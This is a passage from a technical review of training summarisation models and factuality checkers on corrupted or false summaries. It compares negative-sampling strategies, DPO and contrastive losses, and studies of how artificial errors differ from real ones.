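| Summary paired with the top beam-search result | Similarity of the pair | Measures agree | Beam search always preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-best beam-search result | 94.0 | 86.6 | 62.0 |
| Greedy decoding | 82.6 | 86.1 | 36.3 |
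| Random sampling | 34.9 | 72.0 | 66.4 |

Similar pairs worked much better, but only when they were labelled carefully. When two summaries are close in quality, the beam-search summary often isn't the more accurate one, so always preferring it mislabels many pairs. Random sampling produces much less accurate summaries, so the labels are more likely to be right, but the two summaries are too easy to tell apart to teach BART much. The result supports using similar pairs but doesn't show that they must be nearly identical. Ye and colleagues suggest that a similarity of about 70 may be enough. The result also shows that DPO can work well on close pairs, at least when the model wrote both summaries.

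### Correcting the model's drafts

A third way to make pairs is to correct the model's own summary, then use the correction as the preferred text and the original as the rejected one. Mishra and colleagues tried this by having GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 improve summaries written by a small model. For GPT-2, this worked about as well on factuality as corrupting references. Llama 2 did clearly worse with this method than with ordinary training on references, perhaps because the small model's mistakes were too simple to be useful to it.

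Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, used each model's own drafts instead. The task was again to write discharge instructions from hospital notes. A detector marked unsupported content in a draft, and the model revised those parts until the detector found nothing more or the process reached a fixed limit. The researchers then trained the model with DPO to prefer the revision.

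Clinicians who did not know which system had written each summary counted the errors and rated the quality out of 5. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Method | Errors | Fluency | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 29 | 4.05 | 3.83 | 3.23 |
| Training on clinicians' references | 57 | 4.53 | 4.43 | 3.03 |
| Revision when writing, no training | 22 | 4.53 | 4.48 | 3.95 |
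| DPO on drafts and revisions | 15 | 4.05 | 4.28 | 3.90 |

Training on the clinicians' summaries nearly doubled the errors, though it made the text more fluent. DPO roughly halved them without reducing fluency or relevance, and the trained model no longer needed a detector when writing. However, the counts are small, and the table shows the better of two detectors for each method. DPO reduced Gemma 3 4B's errors only from 15 to 13.

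For Llama, the whole reduction came from unsupported content, which fell from 21 errors to 7. The number of statements that contradicted the notes stayed at 8. The detector used for these pairs, MedCat, may explain this. It matches medical concepts in the summary with those in the notes, so it can miss a summary that uses the right concepts but connects them wrongly, as happens when an entity is swapped for another from the same source.

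## How many false summaries to use and which ones

DPO needs one false summary for each true one, while CLIFF's contrastive loss uses four or five per article. Programs can make far more, so researchers have to decide how many to make, how many to show the model at once and which to leave out. Few experiments have tested these choices separately.

### Articles, available negatives and negatives per step

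The amount of training data can mean the number of source documents, the number of negatives available for each document, or the number used alongside the true summary in one training step. For CLIFF, Cao and Wang made 1,617,764 entity swaps from the reference summaries of 287,227 CNN/DailyMail training articles, but each training step used only four negatives per article, drawn at random. For XSum, it used five.

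The table gives the number of negatives from each strategy, the average per article, and the QuestEval scores on XSum after contrastive training.

| Strategy | XSum negatives | Per article | CNN/DailyMail negatives | Per article | BART, XSum | PEGASUS, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwapEnt | 438,003 | 2.1 | 1,617,764 | 5.6 | 33.30 | 33.09 |
| MaskEnt | 360,795 | 1.8 | 1,050,200 | 3.7 | 33.32 | 33.09 |
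| MaskRel | 391,224 | 1.9 | 1,345,317 | 4.7 | 33.35 | 33.06 |
| RegenEnt | 732,986 | 3.6 | 1,941,886 | 6.8 | 33.15 | 33.09 |
| RegenRel | 993,694 | 4.9 | 1,453,044 | 5.1 | 33.22 | 33.16 |
| SysLowCon | 401,112 | 2.0 | 502,768 | 1.8 | 33.35 | 33.21 |
| FactCC's rules | 936,164 | 4.6 | 1,291,710 | 4.5 | 33.15 | 32.96 |

No strategy averaged five negatives per article on XSum. Swaps averaged 2.1 per article, so at most 43% of the articles can have had five different ones. The model was therefore often trained on fewer than five distinct errors per article, even though the setting was five.

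SysLowCon produced the fewest negatives, about 904,000 across both datasets, and had the best XSum scores, though MaskRel tied with it for BART. Cao and Wang conclude that its negatives are more effective for training. A small set can do at least as well as a much larger one, since RegenRel had two and a half times as many negatives on XSum and scored lower with both models. But each strategy also makes different kinds of error, so these results don't show that fewer negatives are better or how much the number matters. A fair comparison of the strategies would use the same number of negatives for each.

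SysLowCon's advantage is also less general than it appears from the totals. On XSum, MaskEnt and MaskRel made fewer negatives than SysLowCon did. On CNN/DailyMail, where SysLowCon's set was by far the smallest, it tied for the best QuestEval score when used to train BART but had the worst when used to train PEGASUS.

Many of these differences are too small to rank the strategies by. When Song and colleagues trained CLIFF three times with different random seeds, the standard deviation of its QuestEval score was between 0.02 and 0.07, depending on the model and dataset. A gap of 0.05 between two strategies could easily be due to chance.

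### More pairs or more documents

Zhu and colleagues trained Flan-T5 with CLIFF's contrastive loss on SAMSum conversations, using pairs of true and falsified summaries from GPT-3.5. They kept the method the same while varying the number of documents and the number of pairs per document.

| Conversations | Pairs per conversation | Total pairs | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 0.893 |
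| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.898 |
| 3,000 | 2 | 6,000 | 0.905 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 9,000 | 0.902 |
| 9,000 | 1 | 9,000 | 0.902 |
| 9,000 | 2 | 18,000 | 0.904 |
| 9,000 | 3 | 27,000 | 0.913 |

More pairs per conversation generally helped a little, although adding a third pair lowered the score slightly with 3,000 conversations. For the same total number of pairs, using more conversations made no clear difference. With 9,000 pairs, for example, the score was 0.902 whether they came from many conversations or few. Increasing the total from 3,000 to 27,000 pairs raised the score by only 0.02.

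Very small sets also worked. Training on 300 conversations, with three pairs for each and no human-written references, gave a score of 0.89, compared with 0.82 for ordinary training on the references for all 14,732 conversations. Most of the gain probably comes from GPT-3.5's true summaries, because adding them to ordinary training on the full dataset raised the score to 0.88 without any false ones. The contrastive loss then raised it to 0.91.

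The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of extra negatives, since each added pair contains a true summary as well as a false one. Zhu and colleagues also used AlignScore to choose the best version of each model, so the scores may be slightly inflated. The conversations average only 94 tokens. Long reports contain more facts to get wrong, so training on them may benefit from more negatives.

*Contrastive Learning for Inference in Dialogue* (2023) varied only the number of negatives per example, from one to four. Results generally improved as the number rose. The task was to draw inferences from conversations, not to summarise them, and the negatives were false answers that came with the dataset. The paper suggests that inferences with enough support in the conversation may need fewer negatives than more speculative inferences do.

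The formula for the contrastive loss gives one reason to expect diminishing returns. Suppose the model can't yet tell true summaries from false ones, so all the similarities are equal. With two true summaries and $N$ false ones, training then pulls the true summaries together with a force of

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{N}{N+1}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. At a temperature of 1.0, the force is 0.50 with one false summary, 0.67 with two, 0.83 with five and 0.91 with ten. Going from one to five adds far more than going from five to ten. Extra negatives can still help by covering different errors, but each also takes memory and computing time.

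Whether more data helps can also depend on the measure. Song and colleagues changed the same name in an article and its summary, then added these altered examples to CLIFF's training data for BART. Increasing them from 5% to 10% of the original training set raised or lowered QuestEval scores by no more than 0.12, but it consistently made the model better at using the new name when the article contained it.

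### Why hard negatives should teach more

A false summary is most useful if the model might otherwise write something like it. In the library example, FactCC's broad groups allow "Leila Marsh gave Harwick Library 12 June on 3 May". A trained summariser would almost never write this, so learning to reject it prevents almost no errors. Replacing £40,000 with £65,000 produces a mistake the model could make, because both sums are in the article and fit the sentence.

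A margin loss automatically gives more weight to hard negatives, as does a contrastive loss at a low temperature. But at the start of training, DPO has the same loss for every pair, however improbable the false summary already is. Choosing the pairs in advance may therefore matter more for DPO.

A good summariser also gives high probabilities to true statements, so selecting the corrupted summaries it rates as likely can increase the share that are mislabelled as false. Suppose a program makes 100 corrupted summaries, of which 10 are still true by accident. If the model gives half of those 10 about the same probability as the reference, but only a tenth of the 90 false ones, selecting the likely summaries leaves 5 true and 9 false. The share of mislabelled negatives rises from 10% to 36%.

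SysLowCon illustrates both sides, because its negatives contain the summariser's own mistakes but also include many correct summaries.

Song and colleagues tested how plausible a replacement name should be, although their altered summaries agree with their altered articles and so aren't negatives. They discarded the top 2% of their ranked candidates and divided the others into a plausible group (the rest of the top quarter), a middle group and an implausible group (the bottom quarter). They then compared the probability of the original name given the original article with the probability of the new name given the altered article. The table shows the average difference (lower is better) for BART on XSum, with altered examples equal to 10% of the training set.

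| Names used in training | Tested on plausible names | Tested on middle names | Tested on implausible names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 0.147 | 0.188 | 0.236 |
| Middle | 0.163 | 0.113 | 0.113 |
| Implausible | 0.285 | 0.159 | 0.081 |

Each model did best, or close to it, on names about as plausible as those in its training data. Training on implausible names carried over poorly to plausible ones, which a summariser is more likely to confuse. Training on moderately plausible names gave the most even results. If negatives behave the same way, training only on the hardest or the easiest examples would leave the model weaker on other errors.

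### Choosing four summaries from 66

Adams and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of ways to choose false summaries. For each hospital record or scientific paper, they built a pool of 66 summaries: 40 entity swaps, 20 in which a language model had filled masked phrases, five paraphrases by GPT-3, and the reference. They could train on only four at a time, two true and two false, because the summaries were long and four filled the graphics processor's memory. Each pool allows 26,550 such sets.

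They fine-tuned the summariser PRIMERA on the references, then continued training with a contrastive loss like CLIFF's, using a different selection strategy for each run. They combined three automatic measures of faithfulness and reported the gain over the fine-tuned model in standard deviations.

| Strategy | What it selects | Hospital | Chemistry | Biomedical | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
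| Hard | Least probable true summaries, most probable false ones | 0.174 | 0.215 | 0.147 | 0.179 |
| Least diverse | True summaries worded alike, and false ones worded alike | 0.315 | 0.101 | 0.093 | 0.170 |
| Smallest margin | True summaries with the lowest faithfulness scores, false ones with the highest | 0.297 | 0.112 | 0.039 | 0.149 |
| Extractive gap | True summaries that copy most from the source, false ones that copy least | 0.278 | 0.046 | 0.067 | 0.131 |
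| Random | Any two true and any two false | 0.133 | 0.085 | 0.165 | 0.128 |
| Average quality | Summaries with middling faithfulness scores | 0.160 | 0.037 | 0.169 | 0.122 |
| Most diverse | True summaries worded differently, and false ones worded differently | 0.290 | 0.043 | 0.029 | 0.121 |
| Largest margin | True summaries with the highest faithfulness scores, false ones with the lowest | 0.313 | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.114 |
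| Easy | Most probable true summaries, least probable false ones | 0.177 | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.083 |

Every strategy improved faithfulness on every dataset, but relevance fell somewhat on average. The hard strategy gained more than twice as much as the easy one, but its lead depends on the chemistry papers. On hospital records, the two were practically tied, and on biomedical papers, random selection did better than hard selection. Without chemistry in the average, the hard strategy would drop from first place to sixth, and the least diverse strategy would be first.

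A related result is stronger but also comes from chemistry. Before the contrastive training, Adams and colleagues measured how much more probable the selected true summaries were than the false ones, according to the model. Across the strategies, the smaller this gap was, the more faithful the trained model's summaries tended to be. The correlation was −0.91, where −1 would mean that the results lay exactly on a falling straight line.

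Adams and colleagues warn that they found trends, not causes, because they could not control for every difference between the sets. Selecting false summaries by probability changes other properties too. Their models copied more from the source than the human writers did, so a probable false summary may also contain more copied text. Probable false summaries may also come more often from the masking method, because a language model makes better-informed replacements than a random swap. The hard strategy changes both the true and the false summaries used in training, so the false ones may not account for all of its benefit.

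The contrastive loss had ten times as much weight on the chemistry papers as on the other datasets, which may be one reason why selection by probability had such a large effect there. On the hospital records, one of the three faithfulness measures gave the same average score, 0.52, to the references, the paraphrases and every type of corrupted summary. It therefore could not distinguish true summaries from false ones on average, which makes the hospital results harder to interpret.

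The result for diversity went against what Adams and colleagues expected. They thought varied wording would cover more kinds of error and stop the model from relying on word overlap. But wording is an imperfect guide to variety of error, because two copies of a summary with different names swapped in can share nearly all their words and still be wrong about different facts.

### Summaries of other documents

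Each training step processes a small batch of documents, and each document can use the summaries of the others as negatives. These in-batch negatives need no program to make them and are almost never mislabelled, but they are usually easy to reject because they are about something else.

In Cao and Wang's automatic scores, in-batch negatives came closer to entity swaps on CNN/DailyMail than on XSum. Human judges found a similar pattern when they compared summaries from BART models trained with negatives to those from an ordinarily trained BART, using 100 articles from each dataset. On CNN/DailyMail, they rated the summaries from in-batch training as more consistent in 20.7% of cases and less consistent in 2.3%, almost the same as the 20.0% and 2.3% for SysLowCon. On XSum, in-batch training did better in 21.7% of cases and worse in 10.3%, compared with 31.3% and 7.0% for SysLowCon. Negatives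 about the right article thus seem to matter more on XSum, where summarisers add more unsupported detail.

A memory queue lets researchers compare each summary with thousands of others without reprocessing them all. Zhang, Dou and colleagues (2022), in *Focus-Driven Contrastive Learning for Medical Question Summarization*, used one to train BART to shorten patients' questions.

1. A second copy of BART's encoder turns the reference summaries in each batch into representations.
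2. The program adds these to a queue of 4,096 and removes the oldest.
3. The model learns to represent each patient's question as similar to its own summary and different from those in the queue.
4. The second encoder moves 0.1% of the way towards the main one at each step. This slow change keeps older representations comparable with newer ones.

For each question, the program also made 64 hard negatives. It found phrases that were in both the question and its reference summary, and replaced them with phrases of the same grammatical type from other summaries. For example, "breast cancer" became "diabetes".

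A large queue needs a low temperature if hard negatives share the same loss term. At CLIFF's temperature of 1.0, 4,096 unrelated summaries with a similarity of 0 would together outweigh one entity swap with a similarity of 0.8 by about 1,800 to one. Zhang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.07, at which the swap would outweigh all 4,096 by about 22 to one. They also put the hard negatives in a separate term, so the queue could not outweigh them.

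They added the two kinds of negative one after the other and measured ROUGE-L on three datasets.

| Training | MeqSum | iCliniq | HealthCareMagic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BART | 43.75 | 44.69 | 39.60 |
| With the queue | 46.89 | 52.06 | 41.46 |
| With the queue and hard negatives | 47.66 | 55.34 | 42.51 |

The queue accounted for most of the improvement, but the hard negatives were added second, when there was less left to gain. ROUGE also measures overlap with the reference, not factual consistency. Unrelated summaries may be unusually useful for this task because the typical error is getting the subject wrong. For example, when a parent asked about gender dysphoria, ordinary BART produced a question about weight loss. News summarisers more often get the subject right and a detail wrong, and using a summary of another article as a negative does little to correct that.

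### Combining methods

Different methods make different errors, so a mixture could cover more of the mistakes that a summariser makes. Cao and Wang tested this by adding one other strategy at a time to SysLowCon. The QuestEval scores for BART on CNN/DailyMail were:

| Negatives | QuestEval |
|---|---|
| SysLowCon alone | 51.05 |
| With SwapEnt | 51.32 |
| With MaskRel | 51.24 |
| With RegenEnt | 51.21 |
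| With MaskEnt | 51.16 |
| With RegenRel | 51.13 |

On this dataset, every combination scored higher than any strategy used alone. SwapEnt may have worked best with SysLowCon because it supplies intrinsic errors, while SysLowCon selects mainly for extrinsic ones. On XSum, adding SwapEnt raised the score only from 33.35 to 33.40, which is within the variation Song and colleagues found between seeds. Adding MaskEnt lowered it to 33.21.

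The gains on CNN/DailyMail may come partly from having more negatives. SysLowCon alone supplies an average of 1.8 per article, fewer than the four that CLIFF draws. SysLowCon and SwapEnt together supply 7.4. About three quarters of these are swaps, so a uniform random draw would contain mostly swaps. A program could instead draw a fixed number from each method, so that the sample doesn't leave out the smaller SysLowCon set.

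### Practical choices

Zhu and colleagues' results support starting with a few thousand documents or fewer and one to three negatives for each. One good negative per document may be enough when documents are plentiful. If they are scarce, for example because they contain private medical data, making more negatives from each one is a reasonable substitute for collecting more documents. Doubling the set makes sense only if a trial shows that the gain exceeds the variation between random seeds.

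Checking labels before selecting hard negatives is safer. A program can first remove corrupted summaries that a checker classifies as true, then rank the rest by the probability the summariser assigns them. Ranking without this check would concentrate mislabelled summaries at the top. Taking some negatives from the top of the ranking and some from the middle also protects against the checker's mistakes, and Song and colleagues' results suggest that it may prepare the model for a wider range of errors.

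A sensible first mixture for news is entity swaps and the summariser's own errors, in fixed proportions. In-batch negatives take little extra compute and are useful with a contrastive loss, especially where summarisers tend to get the subject wrong. With long documents, there may be only enough memory for two negatives per step, but the program can draw a different two each time it returns to the same document.

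## Whether artificial errors resemble real ones

The purpose of training on false summaries is to reduce the errors that summarisers make on their own. The reasoning behind it has four steps:

1. A corrupted reference is false.
2. The original reference is true.
3. The corruption resembles the errors that summarisers make.
4. A summariser that learns to avoid the corruption will therefore make fewer real errors, and a checker that learns to spot it will catch more of them.

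The first two assumptions often fail, because some corrupted summaries are still true and most XSum references contain something the article doesn't support. Filters and repairs can reduce both problems. The third assumption is harder to meet, because real errors differ between datasets and change as models improve. Even if all three hold, the conclusion may not follow, because a model can learn to recognise a corrupted summary without comparing it with the article.

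### Real and artificial errors compared

Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, sorted real and artificial errors into the same four groups. Their examples come from an article about a court case that Australia's consumer watchdog brought against Apple over the new iPad. Paul Anastassiou was Apple's lawyer, and Telstra ran the country's 4G network.

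| Group | Errors it covers |
|---|---|
| Entity | Wrong names, quantities and dates, such as "Paul Telstra" |
| Event | Wrong claims about what happened or who did it, such as a press conference that the article never mentions |
| Noun phrase | Other wrong descriptions, such as an adjective attached to the wrong noun |
| Other | Ungrammatical, repeated or garbled text |

Goyal and Durrett also divided the first three groups into intrinsic and extrinsic errors. In 100 BART summaries of XSum articles, 60% of the errors were extrinsic. They attribute these partly to the unsupported details in XSum's references, and most of the intrinsic errors to the model wrongly combining information from different parts of an article.

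Kryściński and colleagues had collected the CNN/DailyMail summaries, which came from ten models. Only 14% contained an error, and most of the errors were intrinsic and concerned events. These errors typically arose when a model shortened or merged sentences. One summary described two boys from Delaware as being in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there.

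Goyal and Durrett then examined two sets of artificial errors. One followed FactCC's rules, with swaps, negations and random noise. The other used a paraphrasing model's tenth-best version of each reference, on the assumption that low-ranked paraphrases are more likely to contain mistakes. Neither set matched the real errors. In the FactCC set, nearly all intrinsic event errors came from swapped pronouns. An entity swap couldn't have produced the Virgin Islands error, because the place name is correct and only its connection to the boys is wrong.

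These categories involve judgement. When both researchers labelled the same 50 summaries, they agreed 74% of the time on which spans were errors. For the spans that both marked, they agreed on the category 84% of the time.

Cao and Wang, however, found more extrinsic than intrinsic errors on CNN/DailyMail as well as XSum. Their use of newer models probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Goyal and Durrett observed that extrinsic errors on CNN/DailyMail were even rarer in PEGASUS, one of the two models Cao and Wang used.

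In *Mitigating Intrinsic Named Entity-Related Hallucinations of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Shen, Liang and Xuan (2023) counted the errors in 100 summaries that a small version of BART generated for each dataset.

| Error | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Entity, intrinsic | 17 | 23 |
| Entity, extrinsic | 8 | 1 |
| Number | 1 | 13 |
| Time of an event | 5 | 9 |
| Location | 0 | 10 |
| Event | 3 | 19 |
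| Description, negation or spelling | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 36 | 80 |

Entities, numbers and times account for 86% of the errors on CNN/DailyMail and 58% on XSum. Including locations raises the XSum figure to 70%. SwapEnt could have produced one of the errors. An article gave two death tolls for the war in Syria, 310,000 from the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights and at least 220,000 from the United Nations, and the summary attributed the higher figure to the United Nations.

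Swaps look much more realistic in this count than in Goyal and Durrett's, partly because of how the errors are categorised. Shen and colleagues treat a wrong pronoun, such as "his" for "her", as an intrinsic entity error. They also found only one extrinsic entity error on XSum, where other researchers found extrinsic errors to be the most common.

Cao and Wang found that over 55% of intrinsic errors contain a named entity, but an error can contain a name that is correct. In the summary that described Isis Academy as a school named after the militant group, both names were right but the relation between them was wrong. The 55% is therefore closer to an upper limit on the share of intrinsic errors that entity swaps could reproduce.

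Simple replacements may imitate human mistakes better. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, a 2026 paper, sorted 234 corrections printed by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. Of these, 121 fixed a wrong word, 79 fixed a wrong number, and only 30 fixed a phrase that needed more than a word replaced.

### Checkers on real errors

Goyal and Durrett also tested whether the mismatch matters. For each dataset, they trained checkers on about 50,000 examples made with FactCC's rules or 40,000 made by paraphrasing. They tried three designs. The first judges the summary as a whole. The second, DAE, judges each grammatical relation separately and rejects the summary if any of them is unsupported by the article. The third works like DAE but learns only from labels for whole summaries.

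They tested each checker on new artificial errors of the kind it had trained on, then on summaries that people had labelled. The table gives the range of balanced accuracy across the three designs. Chance accuracy is 50%.

| Dataset | Training errors | New artificial errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | FactCC's rules | 94.8–96.4 | 72.3–76.7 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Paraphrases | 91.2–97.8 | 64.4–72.1 |
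| XSum | FactCC's rules | 94.3–96.1 | 50.9–53.6 |
| XSum | Paraphrases | 95.9–97.9 | 51.6–54.2 |

The scores on artificial errors did not predict the failure on XSum. They were also of little use on CNN/DailyMail, where accuracy on artificial errors rose steadily during training while accuracy on real ones fluctuated. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a review of tests for detecting hallucinations, warns of the same problem with artificial test data in general.

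More realistic errors did not necessarily make better training data. On CNN/DailyMail, the paraphrases produced worse checkers than rule-based swaps did, even though the paraphrases came from a text-generating model and their mistakes should have been closer to a summariser's.

Unrealistic errors alone don't explain the near-chance results on XSum. The training data labelled XSum's references as true, although most contain unsupported details. The test, based on Maynez and colleagues' annotations, counted a summary as false if it contained any unsupported word. The checkers had therefore learned to accept many of the kinds of details that made a summary false in the test. FactCC's training data for CNN/DailyMail mostly avoids this problem because its true examples come from the articles themselves. The experiment doesn't show how much of the failure on XSum came from mislabelled references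 rather than unrealistic errors.

Real errors worked much better as training data. Training DAE on 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries raised its balanced accuracy to 78.7%, although the artificial datasets were at least 20 times larger. The checker that judged whole summaries reached only 65.6%, so much of the gain depended on annotators marking the exact words that were wrong. But exact locations weren't enough by themselves, since DAE scored 51.2% with data from the program that applied FactCC's rules, which also recorded which words it had changed.

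Human labels of real errors in XSum summaries did not carry over to CNN/DailyMail. The best checker trained on them scored 55.9% there, compared with 76.7% for the best one trained on artificial errors from CNN/DailyMail itself. Within XSum, the labels did carry over between summarisers. Checkers trained without any summaries from the model under test scored between 74.1% and 85.3%, about the same as checkers trained with some.

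Goyal and Durrett also used their checker to improve a summariser, without using any false summaries. They had the checker mark unsupported words in XSum's references, then ignored those words in cross-entropy training. Crowd workers judged 46.5% of the resulting summaries to be factual on average, up from 37.4% with ordinary training. The sample was only 50 articles, but the result suggests that correcting the second assumption, that references are true, helps on its own.

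### Learning to spot the editing

Shortcut learning happens when a model relies on a feature that gives the right answer in training but has little to do with the intended task. A checker is supposed to compare the summary with the article, but if corrupted summaries share some other feature, the checker can get a low training loss by detecting that feature instead.

FactCC's rules produce errors that are obvious without reading the library article, such as "Leila Marsh gave Harwick Library 12 June on 3 May". Swapping only entities of the same type removes this clue but may leave weaker ones, such as a footballer's name in a sentence about parliament. When a language model writes the false summary, its preferred words and phrases can reveal that the summary is artificial, which is why Lakara and colleagues limited how much their model rewrote.

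New artificial errors contain the same traces, so a checker that relies on them will do well in that test and badly on real summaries. This could explain Goyal and Durrett's results, but the checkers may instead have learned to compare names, and not events, with the article. Hiding the article can help distinguish the two explanations, because a checker that still recognises most of the corrupted summaries must be using clues in the summary alone.

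A summariser can also reduce a contrastive loss by representing text with signs of editing differently from natural text, even if it learns nothing about the facts. Training may then change the style of its summaries without removing their factual errors.

Research on search engines offers a parallel. In *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to find passages that answer a query. The negative examples were either existing passages that looked relevant but weren't, or passages that a language model had written to be misleading. The table gives a score out of 100 for the quality of the top ten results on four datasets.

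| Negatives | mMARCO-zh | HotpotQA | NQ | TQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing passages | 68.82 | 55.88 | 77.15 | 56.75 |
| Generated passages | 0.00 | 6.82 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Both | 69.31 | 55.39 | 74.33 | 53.16 |
| Both, with the researchers' corrections | 71.78 | 57.23 | 78.17 | 59.02 |

Generated passages were almost useless on their own, and adding them to existing ones lowered the score on three of the four datasets. When the researchers grouped passages by their embeddings, about 24% of the generated ones fell into clusters with no existing passages. During training, the model soon learned to reject generated passages based on their origin. By the end, each had less than 1/200 of an existing passage's weight in the loss, but the generated passages still interfered with learning to judge relevance.

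The same study gives some support to entity swaps. The generated passages that blended in with the others more often contained a specific substitution, such as a wrong name or time, while those that clustered apart more often gave vague background. The study's corrected method identifies why a passage answers the query, then makes one of those reasons no longer hold. A further training term makes generated passages harder to tell apart by origin. An entity swap in a reference summary similarly changes one fact and keeps the human-written wording, so it should leave less of a trace than a passage written from scratch.

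Artificial data can be useful even when it is detectably different from real data. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, a 2026 paper on computer vision, found that a classifier could separate real from synthetic examples with very high confidence. The researchers also deliberately trained a model to be right on synthetic data and wrong on real data, and testing it on synthetic data alone would not have revealed the problem. But among models trained normally on synthetic data, error on synthetic examples somewhat predicted error on real ones.

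*HalluPeer* (2026) provides more encouraging evidence from text. It used a language model to insert errors into peer reviews of scientific papers, then trained detectors on the results. The detectors' scores barely changed when a different model inserted the test errors, so the detectors were probably not relying on one model's style. They could still have relied on habits that language models share, or on patterns created by the shared procedure for inserting errors.

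The researchers then tested a 32-billion-parameter detector on 1,161 real reviews in which annotators had found 20 genuine errors. It caught all 20, with a false-positive rate of 22.1%. If that rate applies to whole reviews, the detector also flagged about 250 sound ones. Its balanced accuracy would be 89%. Goyal and Durrett's checkers, which had only 110 million parameters, reached at most 76.7% on real errors after training on artificial ones. With only 20 errors, though, a detector that misses one in ten would have about a 12% chance of catching them all.

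### Why a summariser might benefit anyway

Most of this evidence concerns checkers, whose task differs from a summariser's. A checker has to judge whatever errors a summary contains, so it may miss kinds of error that were not in its training. A summariser learns mainly from reference summaries, and the false summaries only adjust its choices. If the false summaries contain wrong names but not wrong events, training can still reduce the wrong names.

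Huang and colleagues argue that artificial negatives often fail to reproduce summarisers' actual errors, and they train on the models' own mistakes instead. They base this claim on Goyal and Durrett's study. Because they did not train a summariser on artificial errors for comparison, their results show that real errors are useful but leave open whether artificial ones are too.

False summaries may also help without resembling real errors. A summariser rarely summarises the wrong article, yet training with summaries of other articles as false examples made BART more consistent in Cao and Wang's human evaluation. Annotators also found fewer intrinsic and extrinsic errors in its summaries. Learning to tell articles apart may have made the model generally rely more on the source.

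This supports training on artificial errors but weakens the original argument for it. If unrelated summaries work nearly as well as swaps on CNN/DailyMail, learning to reject specific errors can't be the only reason swaps work there. The argument is stronger on XSum, where unrelated summaries helped less.

### Errors in current models' summaries

Large language models rarely write anything as clumsy as "Paul Telstra", so their remaining errors may be harder to imitate with swaps. The share of errors that involve names, numbers or dates is uncertain, partly because researchers classify errors differently. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) puts names, numbers and main subjects in one "entity" category and wrong verbs, prepositions and adjectives in another. RAGTruth, a collection of annotated model outputs, records whether an error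 contradicts the source or adds to it, and whether it is evident or subtle. Belikova and Rykov point out that such categories overlap but don't match one to one, so researchers can't simply combine the counts.

In *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), human annotators examined Llama 3.3 70B's summaries of 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant. They found at least one hallucination in 70.3% of the summaries. Some of the error categories resemble swaps, such as attributing a remark to the wrong speaker. Others are errors that a swap cannot produce, such as putting the conversation in the wrong order, turning a question into a statement or adding a reason for what someone said.

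Ramnath and colleagues have no separate category for errors in names and numbers. In their illustrations, they class replacing "mushroom" with "tofu" as a changed meaning, along with any exaggeration. They also count even true added explanations as errors, which makes their overall error rate high.

Some errors in conversation summaries are also much longer than a name. In a study by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o marked an average of 23% of the tokens in Llama 3.1 8B's unfaithful conversation summaries as unsupported, compared with 8% on CNN/DailyMail.

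Liu and colleagues published a small but detailed list of errors by 2026 models. They gave five models the text of their own paper, which was not yet public, and asked each for an abstract. They found eight errors:

| Model | What the model wrote | What the paper reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Claude comes closest to the human summaries, followed by GPT | GPT comes closest |
| GPT-5.4 | The method controls for verbosity bias | It controls for position bias |
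| Claude Opus 4.6 | Cohen's kappa measures agreement | Krippendorff's alpha does |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Eight linguistic metrics | Seven |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One of the tools is FactCheck | The tool is FaStFact |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Judging its own work mainly raises a model's scores for informativeness and faithfulness | It mainly affects coherence and conciseness |
| Qwen3.5 | The gap is largest on one measure, at 0.08 to 0.13 | The gap is 0.04 to 0.13 across four measures, with no breakdown |
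| Kimi K2.5 | GPT and Claude are the most alike in style | No pair is singled out |

Four of the eight errors replace a single name, term or number, and swapping two names would reproduce the first error in the table. Gemini's mistake about self-judging also puts the wrong terms in an otherwise correct statement. The errors by Qwen and Kimi differ because they add a specific finding where the paper reports only a general one.

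Substitution errors therefore still occur, but a simple swapping program would not produce some of these. A named-entity tagger would probably not recognise "position bias" as something to replace, and SwapEnt could not introduce a term that is missing from the source. The errors are also all plausible, unlike many of FactCC's swaps. In their broader evaluation, Liu and colleagues found that models were especially prone to error when a claim required reasoning or combining information, and swaps do little to imitate such errors.

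Eight errors about one paper can't establish a rate for any model. Goyal and Durrett found that error types varied more between datasets than between summarisers, so a developer would do better to label a sample of summaries produced by the model they intend to use, on the kind of documents it will summarise. If most of the errors are wrong names and figures, swaps are a reasonable way to create false summaries for training. If most are wrong relations or unsupported conclusions, the false summaries need to contain those errors instead.

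## What the experiments show about consistency, fluency and content

A summariser can avoid naming the wrong person by copying whole sentences from the article, writing vaguely or naming nobody. Training on false summaries could therefore reduce errors and still make the summaries worse, so researchers have to check the writing and the content as well as the errors.

### Fluency, relevance and informativeness

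Fluency is whether a summary's sentences are grammatical and natural. Some researchers separately rate coherence, which is how well the sentences fit together. Relevance is whether the summary keeps to the important parts of the source, and informativeness is how many of those parts it includes. In the library example, "Leila Marsh gave money to a library" is fluent, consistent and relevant, but not very informative. "Tom Reid manages Harwick Library" is fluent and consistent, but hardly relevant.

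Zhu and colleagues measured fluency, coherence and relevance with UniEval, an automatic evaluator that gives a separate score for each. Adams and colleagues asked chemists to rank summaries by relevance, and Cao and Wang asked judges to compare summaries for informativeness. Most of the other studies relied on ROUGE. Liu, Sun and Gao, for example, used it to check that their training had not damaged fluency.

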